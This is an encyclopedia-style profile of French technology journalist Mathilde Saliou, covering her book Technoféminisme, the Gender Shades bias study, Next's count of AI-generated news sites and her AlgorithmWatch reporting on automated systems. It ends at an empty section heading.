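# Mathilde Saliou, French technology journalist and author

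## Education, earlier outlets and work at Next

Mathilde Saliou is a French journalist who covers digital technology and its effects on society. She writes for Next (formerly Next INpact), an online publication on technology and digital policy, and has written two books, *Technoféminisme* (Grasset, 2023) and *L'Envers de la tech* ("the other side of tech"). *Technoféminisme* argues that digital technology is not neutral, because it carries over the inequalities of the society that builds it. She has reported on people harmed by automated systems that rank, route or make decisions about them with little or no human review, and on the labour and materials that artificial intelligence requires but its users do not see.

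### Training and first outlets

Saliou's career before 2023 is hard to date. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, describes her in its online profile *Mathilde Saliou* as a graduate of Sciences Po Paris, the French university for political and social sciences, but gives no year or degree title. Sciences Po has a journalism school as well as programmes in politics, law and economics, so it is unclear whether she trained there as a reporter or entered the profession afterwards.

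The same profile names five outlets she has worked for, again without dates. A second list, in Journalismfund's *Mathilde Saliou*, can be roughly dated. Journalismfund, a Brussels-based body that gives grants to investigative reporters, last modified the page in June 2026, but the text still describes her first book as forthcoming in February 2023. It must have been written before then, so the outlets it lists therefore belong to the years before the book. Saliou herself gives a third list in her speaker's biography for a conference session, Dataharvest's *Tapping around the blackbox* (2024). The account below combines the three lists.

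| Outlet | Named by | She had worked there |
|---|---|---|
| RFI, the French public international radio | AlgorithmWatch, Journalismfund | before February 2023 |
| *20 Minutes*, a free news daily | AlgorithmWatch, Journalismfund, Dataharvest | before February 2023 |
| *Slate France*, an online magazine | Journalismfund, Dataharvest | before February 2023 |
| Arte, the Franco-German broadcaster | Journalismfund | before February 2023 |
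| *The Guardian*, the British newspaper | AlgorithmWatch, Dataharvest | by 2024 |
| *Les Inrocks*, a culture magazine | AlgorithmWatch | date unknown |
| Next INpact | AlgorithmWatch | by March 2024, when she was using its new name |

Her role at each of the first six outlets is unknown. The biographies say she "worked for" or "worked with" them, which could mean a staff job, a traineeship or a single commissioned article. So many outlets in a short career would fit freelance work better than a run of permanent posts, but that is a guess. The order in which the outlets are listed doesn't show the order in which she worked for them. *The Guardian* is missing from the list that predates the book, perhaps because she worked there later or because the profile was too short to include every outlet.

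### The question of 2018

Saliou traces her interest in her subject to 2018, when she "wondered if artificial intelligence was sexist". She said this in *Technology imposes a deterministic approach*, an interview on the research site of the French telecoms company Orange. The interview is undated, but she mentions the January 2023 attack on the Three Powers Plaza in Brasília, so she was speaking about five years later.

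She ties the question to *Gender Shades*, a study published that year by Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, the MIT researcher who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. *Gender Shades* found that widely used facial-analysis software worked better on light-skinned men than on dark-skinned women. This was useful to a reporter because it measured a bias that had only been suspected. Google, Microsoft and Facebook then published AI ethics charters. Saliou told Orange that they did so "undoubtedly as a way to avoid being regulated", but offered no evidence for this in the interview.

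The account explains her interest in discrimination by machines, but not whether she was already a technology reporter in 2018 or became one because of the question. She also gives a second motive, which has more to do with journalism than with feminism. She disagrees with the common claim that only experts can understand how digital technology works, and she wanted to explain the basics to a general audience. Journalismfund lists her fields as technology, media and equality, which cover both interests.

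Grasset published *Technoféminisme* in 2023, five years after the question arose. That same year, Saliou held a reporting fellowship on algorithmic accountability at AlgorithmWatch, whose site carries four of her articles. This is her only fellowship or grant with a known date. Her Journalismfund page lists nothing under supported projects, so it does not show that the organization ever funded her work.

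### Next INpact becomes Next

Saliou (2024) gave her title as "Journaliste tech - Next.ink" in *Comment rendre le numérique plus inclusif ?*, the slides for a talk on 16 March 2024. AlgorithmWatch lists Next INpact, the publication's earlier name, among her outlets, so she had also worked there before it was renamed. She was still writing for Next in the autumn of 2026. Her starting date, the form of her contract and whether she has taken on a more senior title since the talk are unknown.

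The site had changed its name by March 2024. Its icon file is in a folder for November 2023, which suggests that the relaunch happened in autumn 2023. The old name survives in the name of the business behind the site, INpact Mediagroup. GESTE, a trade association of French online publishers, issued the press release *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) with Next in July 2026. It lists a Next journalist under that company name but does not identify the company's owner.

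Next sells a Premium subscription and advertises about a terabyte of personal cloud storage on a link to the subscription page. This is unusual for a news site, though less so for one whose readers care about hardware. The share of its income that comes from subscribers is unknown. Its sections cover hardware, software, security, law, the economy, social networks, science and space, with separate headings for AI and digital society. Next also publishes a charter of ethics.

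Saliou's beat evidently cuts across Next's sections. In *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l'IA nous arrange*, published on 2 October 2026 and filed under law, Saliou (2026) interviewed the sociologist Clément Le Ludec about the people who prepare data for AI systems. Nine days earlier, her byline had appeared on an episode of Next's podcast *Entre la chaise et le clavier* ("between the chair and the keyboard"), filed under digital society. In that episode, *ECC #12 : Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, Saliou (2026) presented another sociologist's map of who is who in French arguments about technology, intended for listeners trying to follow the presidential campaign.

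### The inventory of AI-generated news sites

The newsroom's largest investigation of these years is the work of Saliou's colleagues, above all Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative reporter who has covered surveillance and privacy since the late 1990s. It is an inventory of French-language news sites whose articles come mostly from generative AI. Waugh (2025) reports in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that Manach noticed unfamiliar news sites at the start of 2024 and found about 70 of them. By October, with the help of his journalism students, he had found 250. He then began working with reporters from the daily *Libération*.

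The later figures come from Next. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), which Next wrote with Wikimedia France, the French association that supports Wikipedia, puts the count at 1,000 in January 2025 and nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Waugh reported more than 4,000 in July 2025, and GESTE's release reported nearly 15,000 a year later. These are counts of sites found, and the search widened over that time. Next released a free browser extension that warns readers when they land on a listed site and lets them report new ones, and readers have sent more than 5,000 reports. Better detection must explain some of the rise, but detection would have to improve a great deal to explain a twentyfold increase in under two years.

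According to Waugh, the sites' owners are mostly specialists in search-engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank well. Some sell links that push up the ranking of other sites. Others aim for Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on Android phones and in Google's apps. When a reader taps through to the site, the owner earns money from advertisements supplied by Google's own AdSense service. Alarming headlines do best. One invented story was about banknotes disappearing from France in October 2025. Google told Waugh that its systems keep "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover.

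Next worked with GESTE and Médiamétrie, the company that measures French media audiences, to find out how many people read these sites. Krug and Manach (2025) presented the results in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* at a conference on media and AI on 18 December 2025. The first edition found 15.7 million visitors for October 2025. By April 2026, GESTE reports, the number had reached 23 million a month, or nearly 40% of people in France, and the audience leaned towards those over 50. Visitors do not stay long, and they open a third as many pages as visitors to traditional media do.

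Truong's article reports a 60% rise in six months, which matches the change between the rounded shares of 25% and 40%, but the visitor numbers in GESTE's release give a rise of about 46%. The release also traces more than 60% of the traffic to Google. But the 232 sites measured were included because they appeared in the top 1,000 of Google Discover or among the recommendations of Microsoft's MSN portal, so Google's large share is partly a result of how the sample was chosen. The figure doesn't show how the thousands of other sites find readers, or whether they do. It is also consistent with Google's reply to Waugh, since a filter can stop most of the junk and still let through enough to reach millions.

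Next's journalists judge by eye whether a site belongs on the list. Waugh describes signs such as authors who exist nowhere else online and pictures with no photographer or agency credit. Manach keeps the full list secret because owners tend to move to new addresses once someone exposes them, so outsiders cannot audit it. In the best check so far, Next gave Wikipedia's volunteers a list of a little more than 800 sites that Wikipedia articles cited as sources. Truong reports that the volunteers reviewed them and found no false positives. That is a good result for a method that relies on judgement, but the check covered a small part of the inventory, and Next co-wrote the article that reports it.

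Next has devoted about sixty articles to the subject. Waugh interviewed the journalist Manach, who also presented the audience figures with Médiamétrie's Bertrand Krug and is listed as Next's contact on GESTE's release. None of these accounts credits Saliou with a part in the inventory.

### Talks and the newsletter

Three of Saliou's talks took place in 2024, the year after *Technoféminisme* came out. At the first, on Monday 12 February, she presented the book at DK, a venue in Brussels. *Technofeminism*, the announcement by the Brussels arts organisation Constant, omits the year, but 12 February fell on a Monday in 2024 and a Sunday in 2023. Constant's partner Tactic ran the evening as part of a monthly series of critical discussions about digital technology, which also covers surveillance, ecological effects and free software.

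A month later, on 16 March, Saliou spoke at the general assembly of April, a French association that promotes free software, meaning programs that anyone may use, study, change and share. Magali Garnero, April's president, describes the day in *J'ai kiffé l'Ag de l'April 2024!!* (Bookynette, 2024). The assembly took place in a lecture theatre at Polytech Sorbonne, an engineering school in Paris. The morning consisted of sixteen six-minute lightning talks, open to everyone. The organisers wanted a woman to give a longer, members-only talk in the afternoon, and Saliou accepted. She had half an hour, just before the activity report, to discuss how to make digital technology more inclusive.

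The third talk was at Dataharvest, a yearly European conference for investigative and data journalists. The session covered how to investigate technology's impact on society, and its title included the word "blackbox", the usual term for a system whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. In her biography for the conference, Saliou says she studies both how technology affects society and how society shapes new technology.

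Outside Next, Saliou publishes a monthly newsletter, *Technoculture*, under her own name. It existed by March 2024, when the slides for her April talk gave its address. It offers reflections on how digital technology affects society, practical tools and cultural recommendations, though its subjects range more widely. The issue of 19 October 2026, *Il faut qu'on parle de violence* (Saliou, 2026), is about violence, including institutional violence. In it, she told readers that she was writing in a hurry because she was filming a documentary, and that topics she had no time to treat properly were piling up, including the effect of AI on writing and the place of eugenics in the history of AI.

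## Technoféminisme: the argument that digital technology is not neutral

Technofeminism is the study of how technology and gender inequality shape each other. Saliou used the word as the title of her first book, subtitled *Comment le numérique aggrave les inégalités* ("how digital technology worsens inequalities"). Her argument has three steps. First, a narrow group of people builds digital technology in an unequal society. Second, that inequality passes into the data and design of what they build. Third, the online harassment and exclusion that follow do damage offline. These steps need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence for the second is by far the best.

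### Wajcman's word and Saliou's

The term "technofeminism" predates Saliou's book. The sociologist Judy Wajcman (2004), in *TechnoFeminism*, used it for a position between two other feminist views. Some earlier feminists had treated technology as an instrument of male power, which left women little to do except refuse it. Cyberfeminists expected the internet to free women from gender largely by itself. Wajcman thought both overestimated the power of technology itself. She describes technology as "both a source and a consequence of gender relations", a phrase Wajcman (2010) kept in *Feminist theories of technology*. Men's dominance of engineering affects what gets built, and what gets built affects what counts as men's or women's work. Neither is fixed, because people can use machines in ways their makers never planned.

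Saliou writes only about digital technology, while Wajcman also covers kitchens, offices and reproductive medicine. But Saliou looks beyond gender, Wajcman's central concern, to racism, social class, disinformation and conspiracy movements. Her book is also less one-sided than its subtitle, which presents technology only as a source of inequality. Announcing an evening that Tactic organised around the book in February 2024, Constant summarised the book as an account of a web where women have found a voice, from the first feminist forums to #MeToo, and where minorities still meet the violence they know offline.

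Wajcman and Saliou also mean different things by the determinism they object to. Wajcman rejects the belief that technology drives social change on its own. Saliou, in her interview with Orange, objects that services which profile their users put them into "simple boxes", although people have mixed origins and keep changing.

### Who builds the technology

Saliou told Orange that the leaders of French technology companies, and the venture capitalists who fund them, are mainly white men. She added that they come from an elite that could afford expensive training. She gave no figures. Wajcman does, but hers are American and more than twenty years old. Women made up 33% of graduates in computer and information science and 20% in engineering, and their share of jobs in information technology, electronics and communications had fallen from 37% in 1993 to 28%. The premise about who builds technology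 is plausible enough, but it takes more work to show whether this affects the technology itself.

Her example of that step is video games. In the 1980s, she says, publishers targeted young men in Western countries because this secured their income. They sold them "militarised masculinity", in which the player saves his country or a princess. The motive was commercial, so a firm need not dislike women to exclude them through design. The pattern did not have to last, and independent publishers now make games with more inclusive stories. Saliou points readers to a selection by the curator Chloé Desmoineaux. Wajcman gives a similar example, the "smart house" of around 2000, whose designers thought about heating, lighting, security and entertainment but showed little interest in housework.

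Saliou thinks companies need diverse teams to build products that serve all their users. She also mentions the business argument that a firm whose product fails half the population may lose half its customers. Her own example of the game publishers counts against that argument, because they narrowed their audience to protect their revenue.

Knowing who designed a product is also not enough to predict its effects. Men from the telegraph industry designed the telephone for business, but women made it a way to socialize. Manufacturers aimed the microwave oven at single men, but women adopted it to spend less time cooking. Wajcman, who gives both examples, also notes that women entering technical work have had to give up major parts of their gender identity to fit in. A company could therefore hire more women and change very little else.

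The best reply is the more modest claim that a mixed team is more likely to include someone who notices a fault, whether or not the company then fixes it. Wajcman says only that more women in technology "may bring significant advances". Saliou's point about class also matters, because hiring women from the same expensive schools would still leave teams fairly narrow in background.

### What *Gender Shades* measured

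Saliou relies on *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) for bias in data, and connects the study with her first questions about sexist AI. She told Orange that it showed models were better at "recognising the faces" of light-skinned men. This is imprecise, because *Gender Shades* tested gender classification, in which software labels a photographed face "male" or "female", whereas face recognition identifies a person by matching one image with another. A gender classification error misdescribes someone but does not by itself lead police to the wrong person.

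Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. In two existing test collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, so a product could fail on most of them and still score well. The researchers therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which rank high for women in parliament and together have a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. They labelled gender using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

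The error rates were as follows.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have thought all three products usable. Face++ is the odd one because its software made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men but failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women, so neither skin colour nor gender alone can explain the errors.

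Buolamwini and Gebru call their measure positive predictive value, which normally means the share of "female" answers that are right, but their figures make sense only as the share of each group that the software classified correctly. Weighting IBM's error rates for darker-skinned women and men by the size of the two groups gives 22.4%, exactly the rate in the study for all darker faces. The common reading, that IBM's product took about one darker-skinned woman in three for a man, is therefore correct.

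Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether better photographs from the European parliaments could explain the gap. They looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who included people of both skin groups and whose portraits were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. The other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the zero error rates for that group are less reliable, but picture quality can't account for a gap of that size.

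The cause is less certain. In her slides for April, Saliou put the programmers' proverb "Garbage in, garbage out" directly before *Gender Shades*, which implies that bad training data produced the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the unequal results but could not test this, because the companies had not disclosed their training data. They suggested that darker skin might correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that the data under-represented, which is the most likely explanation.

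### Later tests, and whether bias can be repaired

If a bias can be measured, engineers can presumably correct it, which makes it look more like a bug than the mark of an unequal society. The history of these products partly supports this objection. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies singled out in *Gender Shades* had updated their software and substantially narrowed the gaps, above all for darker-skinned women. The inequality was therefore not permanent. But the products were already on sale when Buolamwini and Gebru tested them, and the improvement came after the results were public. Saliou's argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody should assume a product treats people equally before someone has checked.

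The same paper cites 2019 tests by the US standards agency NIST that are closer to what Saliou described to Orange, because they concerned the recognition of individuals. A false positive in such a test means that the software declares two different people to be the same person, a mistake that can lead to a wrongful accusation. The rates of false positives differed between demographic groups by factors of ten or more.

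Better data cannot fix some faults. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes another 2019 study, which tested gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on photographs sorted by hashtag. The four services were right 98.3% of the time on average for pictures tagged "woman", though this figure is not broken down by skin colour. They did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all, because they had only two answers to choose from.

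The repairs at a few large companies also did not reach all the software in circulation. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports tests of Amazon's Rekognition and two open-source packages, InsightFace and DeepFace, on faces sorted by attractiveness and ethnicity. DeepFace scored 67.5% on women categorised as attractive and 21.2% on those categorised as unattractive. Error rates were highest for Black women categorised as unattractive, at 44.4% for InsightFace and 85.9% for DeepFace. The faces and products differ from those in *Gender Shades*, so the results can't be used to measure how far the field has moved since 2018, but they show that a developer could still pick up a tool with larger errors than any in that study.

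By 2026 researchers were also studying software that generates faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* examines the gender and skin tone of the people that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produce. Bias in these images is harder to correct than an error rate, because an invented person has no true gender for the software to get wrong. Calling the output biased requires deciding what mix of people it should show. It could reflect the population as it is, a profession as it is, or a profession as it might be, and choosing between these is not a technical decision.

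### Harassment and its effects offline

Saliou opens the book with online harassment rather than algorithms. She told Orange that she chose this subject to show what women feel when they go online, and she compares it with harassment in the street. She also discusses masculinist forums, where men gather around hostility to feminism. She argues that if harassment can spread there unchecked, it has effects elsewhere. Its targets may suffer depressive symptoms and, in the most serious cases, suicidal tendencies, and the most radicalised participants may commit murder. She adds that movements that challenge democratic institutions use the same dynamics, citing the attacks on the US Capitol and on government buildings in Brasília.

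The effect on targets is the easiest to accept, since online insults reach real people. It is harder to establish that forums lead to murder. A man who kills after years on such forums may have gone there because he was already violent, and Saliou gave Orange no figures that would distinguish this from the forums making him violent. Online organising is one of many causes of the riots.

In *On se voit demain ?*, Saliou (2026) wrote that a panel at the Fête de l'Humanité, a festival near Paris, would cover how advertising-funded networks profit from the hate they host, distribute and amplify. This is her answer to the objection that users are to blame for harassment and a forum is merely where they meet. Only the claim about amplification does much to support her case. A network that merely hosted hateful posts would still resemble a neutral venue, but a company whose ranking software shows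 them to more readers, because angry readers stay longer and see more advertisements, has made a decision about what spreads. How much ranking contributes to the spread of hate is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by network.

### Objective, impartial, neutral

At the March 2024 assembly of the association April, Saliou challenged three claims in turn: that digital technology is objective, impartial and neutral. She began with a dystopia, inviting the audience in her slides to imagine a world where half the population… and leaving the sentence unfinished. Next come an image based on *Femmes invisibles*, a book by Caroline Criado Perez, and two pay scales. One runs from €1,600 gross a month at the start of a career to €2,200 in the middle, the other from €2,600 to €8,500. The slide does not name the two careers. Pay in the second starts about 60% higher and rises to nearly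 four times as much as in the first.

She cited *Gender Shades* and *Coded Bias*, a documentary by Shalini Kantayya, to challenge the idea that digital technology is objective. To challenge the idea that it is impartial, she cited two works on women in free and open-source software, one by Hanna Wallach from 2004 and one by Bianca Trinkenreich and colleagues from 2021. This second criticism applied directly to her audience, since April's community is in principle open to anyone. Women who stay away may prefer to do so, but Wajcman's description of hacker culture, with its sixteen-hour days and its pride in mastering the machine, suggests how that culture might shape their preference.

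The slide on neutrality contains only the question. Saliou answers it in the Orange interview, where she says that the digital world is not separate from patriarchal society because people who live in that society built it. This argument from origins proves too much, since it would also mean that arithmetic is not neutral, because patriarchal societies produced that too. Her examples support a better argument, which is that digital technology reflects choices that could have been made differently and suited other people. Someone decided which players a game was for, and someone decided that a classifier would have two gender categories. This argument does not depend on errors in the software, so it still holds if they can be fixed.

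### Education, connection and power

Saliou offers what she calls "three simple routes", which she says are more or less those of feminist and environmental movements. The first is education. If people understand the main principles of digital technology, it will stop feeling like something alien that controls them. This education is for everyone who uses a phone, unlike the programmes that steer girls towards engineering, whose progress Wajcman described as "halting". It would help people see a problem but wouldn't give them any means of fixing it.

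The second remedy changed between the interview and the talk. In the Orange interview, she spoke of making links. She said that computing professionals should stop working in isolation, that AI developers should talk to end users, who may not know what data goes into a system, and that the conversation should include whether people want a given technology at all. In her talk to April, she spoke of responsibility and of looking after the commons, the resources that a community shares and maintains, such as free software. This wording suited an audience that does that work. In a company, developers who listen carefully to users may still lack the authority to decide whether a product ships.

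Finally, Saliou wants the law to redistribute power. Her example is Facebook, which she says more than half of humanity uses and one person controls. Her usage figure is too high, since Facebook had about three billion monthly users in 2023, in a world of eight billion. Her main point, though, is the concentration of control. She adds that the internet's own distributed governance shows that distributed models are possible. But Facebook grew on that same internet, and distributed control of the network did not stop one company from concentrating control over a service built on it, so redistributing power still depends on the law.

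Échirolles, a town of 37,000 people outside Grenoble, is a smaller example of a shift of control. Saliou, who left Next at the end of October 2026, interviewed the town's director of digital strategy, Nicolas Vivant, for her last episode of its podcast. Over five years, his teams have been moving the town's services off platforms it does not control, with an emphasis on free software. Saliou (2026) returned to the episode in *Quitter Microsoft et se voir irl*, after a Microsoft outage that began on 12 November disrupted companies, local authorities and associations. Échirolles had both a political demand for the change and the technical skill to make it, which fits her view that education alone is not enough. Social networks are harder to replace than a town's office software because the town can't move its residents' friends to another network.

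Saliou was still receiving invitations because of the book three years after it came out. In the spring of 2026 she spoke to a commission on generative AI and vulnerability at the Conseil de l'IA et du Numérique, a French advisory body, and based her testimony on *Technoféminisme* and her work since. In November she announced a round table on masculinism and young people at a Paris town hall, and a lecture in Arcueil on gender in online public space, including "shadow banning", when a platform quietly makes a user's posts harder to find. Invitations are weak evidence of how sound an argument is, especially when they come from hosts like Tactic and April, who already shared much of her outlook, though the commission had less reason to agree with her.

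## Reporting on people harmed by automated systems

In 2023, Saliou applied the argument of her book to individual people's cases as a reporting fellow at AlgorithmWatch. The nonprofit investigates automated systems and campaigns on them, but it told applicants for its Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship that they would not have to campaign.

AlgorithmWatch set up the fellowship because it thought journalists examined too few automated systems and spoke to too few of the people affected. In the first round, it paid fellows €1,200 a month for six months. They were to produce about one story a month in English, spend around 20 hours a month on it, and explain what had gone wrong if a story failed. They needed no technical background. AlgorithmWatch (2023) announced in August that Saliou was one of five fellows in a second group, who would work until December. It had chosen them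 from the runners-up of the first round, which drew over 100 applications.

Saliou's four articles rely mostly on what people told her. Twenty hours a month is enough time for interviews and some reading, but not for testing a large system.

### Navigation apps in small towns

One example of a suitable story in the call for applicants was about routing software that sends cars down restricted roads, and Saliou wrote a very similar story. According to AlgorithmWatch's summary, she argues that apps such as Google's and Waze redirect traffic to secondary roads that cannot handle it, and that small cities can do little about it.

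Drivers' phones report their position and speed, so the app can detect when a motorway slows down. It then looks for the fastest way round, "with no concern for which roads are used", according to The Agility Effect. A village street may save each driver a few minutes, but the app gives the same advice to hundreds of drivers at once. Communications of the ACM describes an American lane that normally carried 125 cars and light trucks a day. Whenever there was a delay on the nearby interstate, the apps sent 600 drivers down it, and at least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing.

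France has similar cases. Saint-Montan has 180 residents and reports 1,000 vehicles a day in its narrow streets, according to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France. Caroline Janvier, a member of parliament, raised the problem with the transport minister in a written question, *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*.

Towns can still control their own roads, though they have no say in how navigation apps route drivers. In Parmain, north of Paris, a resident counted 1,200 cars a day passing her house. The town put up a no-entry sign that exempted residents and services, and traffic fell to 20 cars a day, according to *French village's action to stop Waze sending cars onto its rural roads*. The two counts may not be comparable, but the drop is too large for that to matter much. Leonia, in New Jersey, closed around 60 streets to non-residents at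 rush hour. However, a town's sign may simply move the cars to the next village.

Some officials also like the apps. The manager of Lyon's traffic control room told Sciences Po researchers that Waze "solves problems for us" by keeping cars away from bottlenecks. Google Research has tested coordinated routing on real trips and found that dispersing even a small fraction of them helps. But the villages are complaining about dispersal, so a system that worked better for the region could still be worse for Parmain.

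### Musicians and the pre-save

In *Work Inside the Machine*, Saliou turned to musicians, who can at least choose whether to use the software that burdens them. A pre-save lets listeners add a track to their library before its release. The musician gets a link from a company such as DistroKid, Ditto or Linkfire and posts it online. Fans who click connect their streaming accounts, and the company collects data such as their email address, country and type of subscription. The fans get a notification when the track comes out. Their early listening helps the platform's software decide whether to recommend the track to other listeners, and an editor may then add it to a playlist. The composer David Abakan compared the process to "a multi-stage rocket ship".

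Newcomers have to spread these links themselves, without the fan accounts that stars have. The singer and feminist activist Mathilde, who shares Saliou's first name, said she spends 80% of her time on promotion and 20% on music. She earns €4,000 from 1.5 million streams and gives half to her producer. Abakan earns about the same rate, at under €400 for 150,000 streams. Mathilde would need over 1.1 million streams a month to keep €1,500 after paying her producer.

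Saliou put the complaint to Deezer but quotes no reply from Spotify. Aurélien Herault, Deezer's chief innovation officer, said a pre-save was "just one signal among others" and would not transform a new artist's prospects. He advised young artists to ignore the data and concentrate on their music. Both sides could be right, since a weak signal may still be the only one an unknown musician can influence before a release. The article does not report how many extra streams a pre-save brings.

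It is also unclear how much of the burden is new. Mathilde has been promoting herself since 2008, and said that finding a way to exist online had been the one constant as platforms came and went. *Influencer Creep* (Bishop, 2025) describes sculptors and painters doing the same kind of work, so streaming can't be the only cause. The way one platform affects another does seem specific to these platforms. Mathilde said that when harassers target her on a social network, or the network hides her posts, her streams may suffer too. Meta sells verified accounts, but hers would have to show her photograph and full name, which she fears her harassers would use.

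### Changing a name and gender

Saliou's article *For Trans People, Online Transitioning Can Be a Nightmare* follows a trans man called Eliott through the French administration. He applied to change his name and gender in June 2020 and got approval in January 2021. Correcting his birth certificate took a week, but he then had to correct his details everywhere else.

Social security gave Eliott the most trouble after his legal gender changed. A database needs an identifier to tell one person's records from another's, and a good identifier never changes. The French social security number serves as one, but it starts with 1 for a man and 2 for a woman, so the design treats sex as fixed. When Eliott's legal gender changed, his number became wrong. The administration could not correct it as it would a misspelt street name, because the number connected him to his past claims and sick leave, so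 it gave him a new account with a new number. A search for the new number finds no history unless someone records that both numbers belong to the same person.

That is a reconstruction, since Saliou quotes nobody from social security, but it fits what Eliott told her. He lost his medical history, his sick-leave documents and the record of his payments. The administration also closed his old account two weeks before it processed the new one, leaving him with a temporary certificate. Daisy Letourneur of the feminist organisation Toutes des femmes said this can become a real problem for someone with a long illness.

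The other difficulty was that each institution kept its own copy of his identity.

| Institution | What happened to Eliott's record |
|---|---|
| Social security | New number after two to three months, old history lost |
| Welfare office | Gender corrected, former name kept |
| Bank | Name corrected, but the new card still said "madam" |
| Tax office | Fully correct after a year |
| Employer | Staff records corrected quickly, website never |
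| Employer's insurer | Unchanged until he contacted it himself |

The welfare office and the bank made opposite mistakes, which suggests that both stored name and gender separately and had no procedure for changing them together. The welfare office would not correct the name until it saw his new identity card, which took another three months.

Violet transitioned in 2022. Her new region's welfare office didn't know about the change because the information had stayed with her old office, and some of her benefits stopped for two months. Saliou mentions the software that French agencies use to detect fraud, but she doesn't establish whether software or a clerk stopped Violet's payments. Much of the article is about poor record-keeping, which can cause this kind of harm even when no algorithm makes a decision.

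People who change their surname when they marry keep their medical history because the surname isn't part of the number. A better design would use a number that encodes nothing about the person and store name and gender in fields that staff can edit. With the existing numbers, the administration could link the old account to the new one, but it would have to restrict who could see the link. Years after Letourneur's transition, her former name turned up in a database at her child's school, and she had to out herself to explain it. These changes would help other people too. BIMA's *Transitioning My Data* points out that systems rarely allow for a change of name or email address, although some people change their names to hide from abusive partners.

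### Who can contest a decision

Saliou wrote her remaining article, *Fighting in the Dark*, with two AlgorithmWatch colleagues, Kayser-Bril and Bellio. They interviewed people who had fought back and concluded that individuals can rarely enforce their rights under European law.

Miriam Al Adib, a gynaecologist in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, found that schoolboys had used an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of her daughter and other girls. She posted a video asking other victims to come forward, and their mothers went to the police. The apps remained available after the boys stopped.

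In November 2023, the researcher Soizic Pénicaud and several organisations used freedom of information requests to obtain details of the algorithm that France's welfare agency uses to look for fraud. Statistical analysis showed that the algorithm treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people in general as greater risks, which in many cases led to the automatic suspension of benefits. Regulators and politicians had not acted on the finding when the article appeared.

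Jerzy Afanasjew sat on the board of SIN, a Polish charity that advises young people on reducing the harm from drugs. In 2018 Facebook began removing SIN's posts, then a page and an Instagram account, under a rule against selling drugs. Actual dealers avoided detection by using code words such as "green socks" for marijuana. SIN used Facebook's appeal button but never reached a human, so it sued under a Polish law that protects an organisation's reputation. A ruling was due in March 2024.

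The obvious law to test these cases against is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

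Few of the people in Saliou's articles could use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. SIN couldn't because the GDPR protects people, not organisations, and the residents of Parmain couldn't because Waze made no decision about them. The boys in Almendralejo broke other rules, but no automated system had made a decision about the girls' rights. The EU's Digital Services Act would now help SIN more, because it requires large platforms to give reasons for removals and bars them from deciding appeals by automated means alone.

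A welfare agency can argue that its algorithm only selects files and that an official decides, so the decision is not "solely" automated. The EU Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. That dispute began with a phone contract costing €10 a month, and few people would go to the EU's highest court over such a small sum.

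Eliott's best remedy was a different part of the GDPR, Article 16, which entitles people to have wrong data corrected. Organisations normally have a month to respond, or three in complicated cases. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects a record must also tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. If Eliott's employer had given his details to the insurer, it should have told the insurer about the change. The Court of Justice strengthened these rights in two rulings in 2025. In January it held that the French railway company's ticketing site did not need to make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and in March it held that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery before correcting a refugee's recorded gender.

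So the law offers more protection than the article's claim that "current laws fail to protect the victims" implies, and the article's evidence is about enforcement. Anastasia Dedyukhina complained to the Spanish data protection authority in 2021 about face recognition at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The authority fined the organisers €200,000, but it took two years, and she needed help filing the complaint from a friend who specialised in AI regulation. A French engineer who reported that recruitment software could share blocklists of applicants received only an acknowledgement. Some welfare recipients told the reporters they would not ask how the algorithm treated them, because the people who handle such requests also oversee their payments.

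Equality law has similar limits. Tech Policy Press' *Europe is looking to water down AI protections. It should reinforce them* notes that equality law can shift the burden of proof to the defendant, but still leaves individuals with the cost and risk of going to court. The GDPR may also become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions under Article 22 and letting them refuse personal data requests they consider abusive.

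### Investigating a closed system

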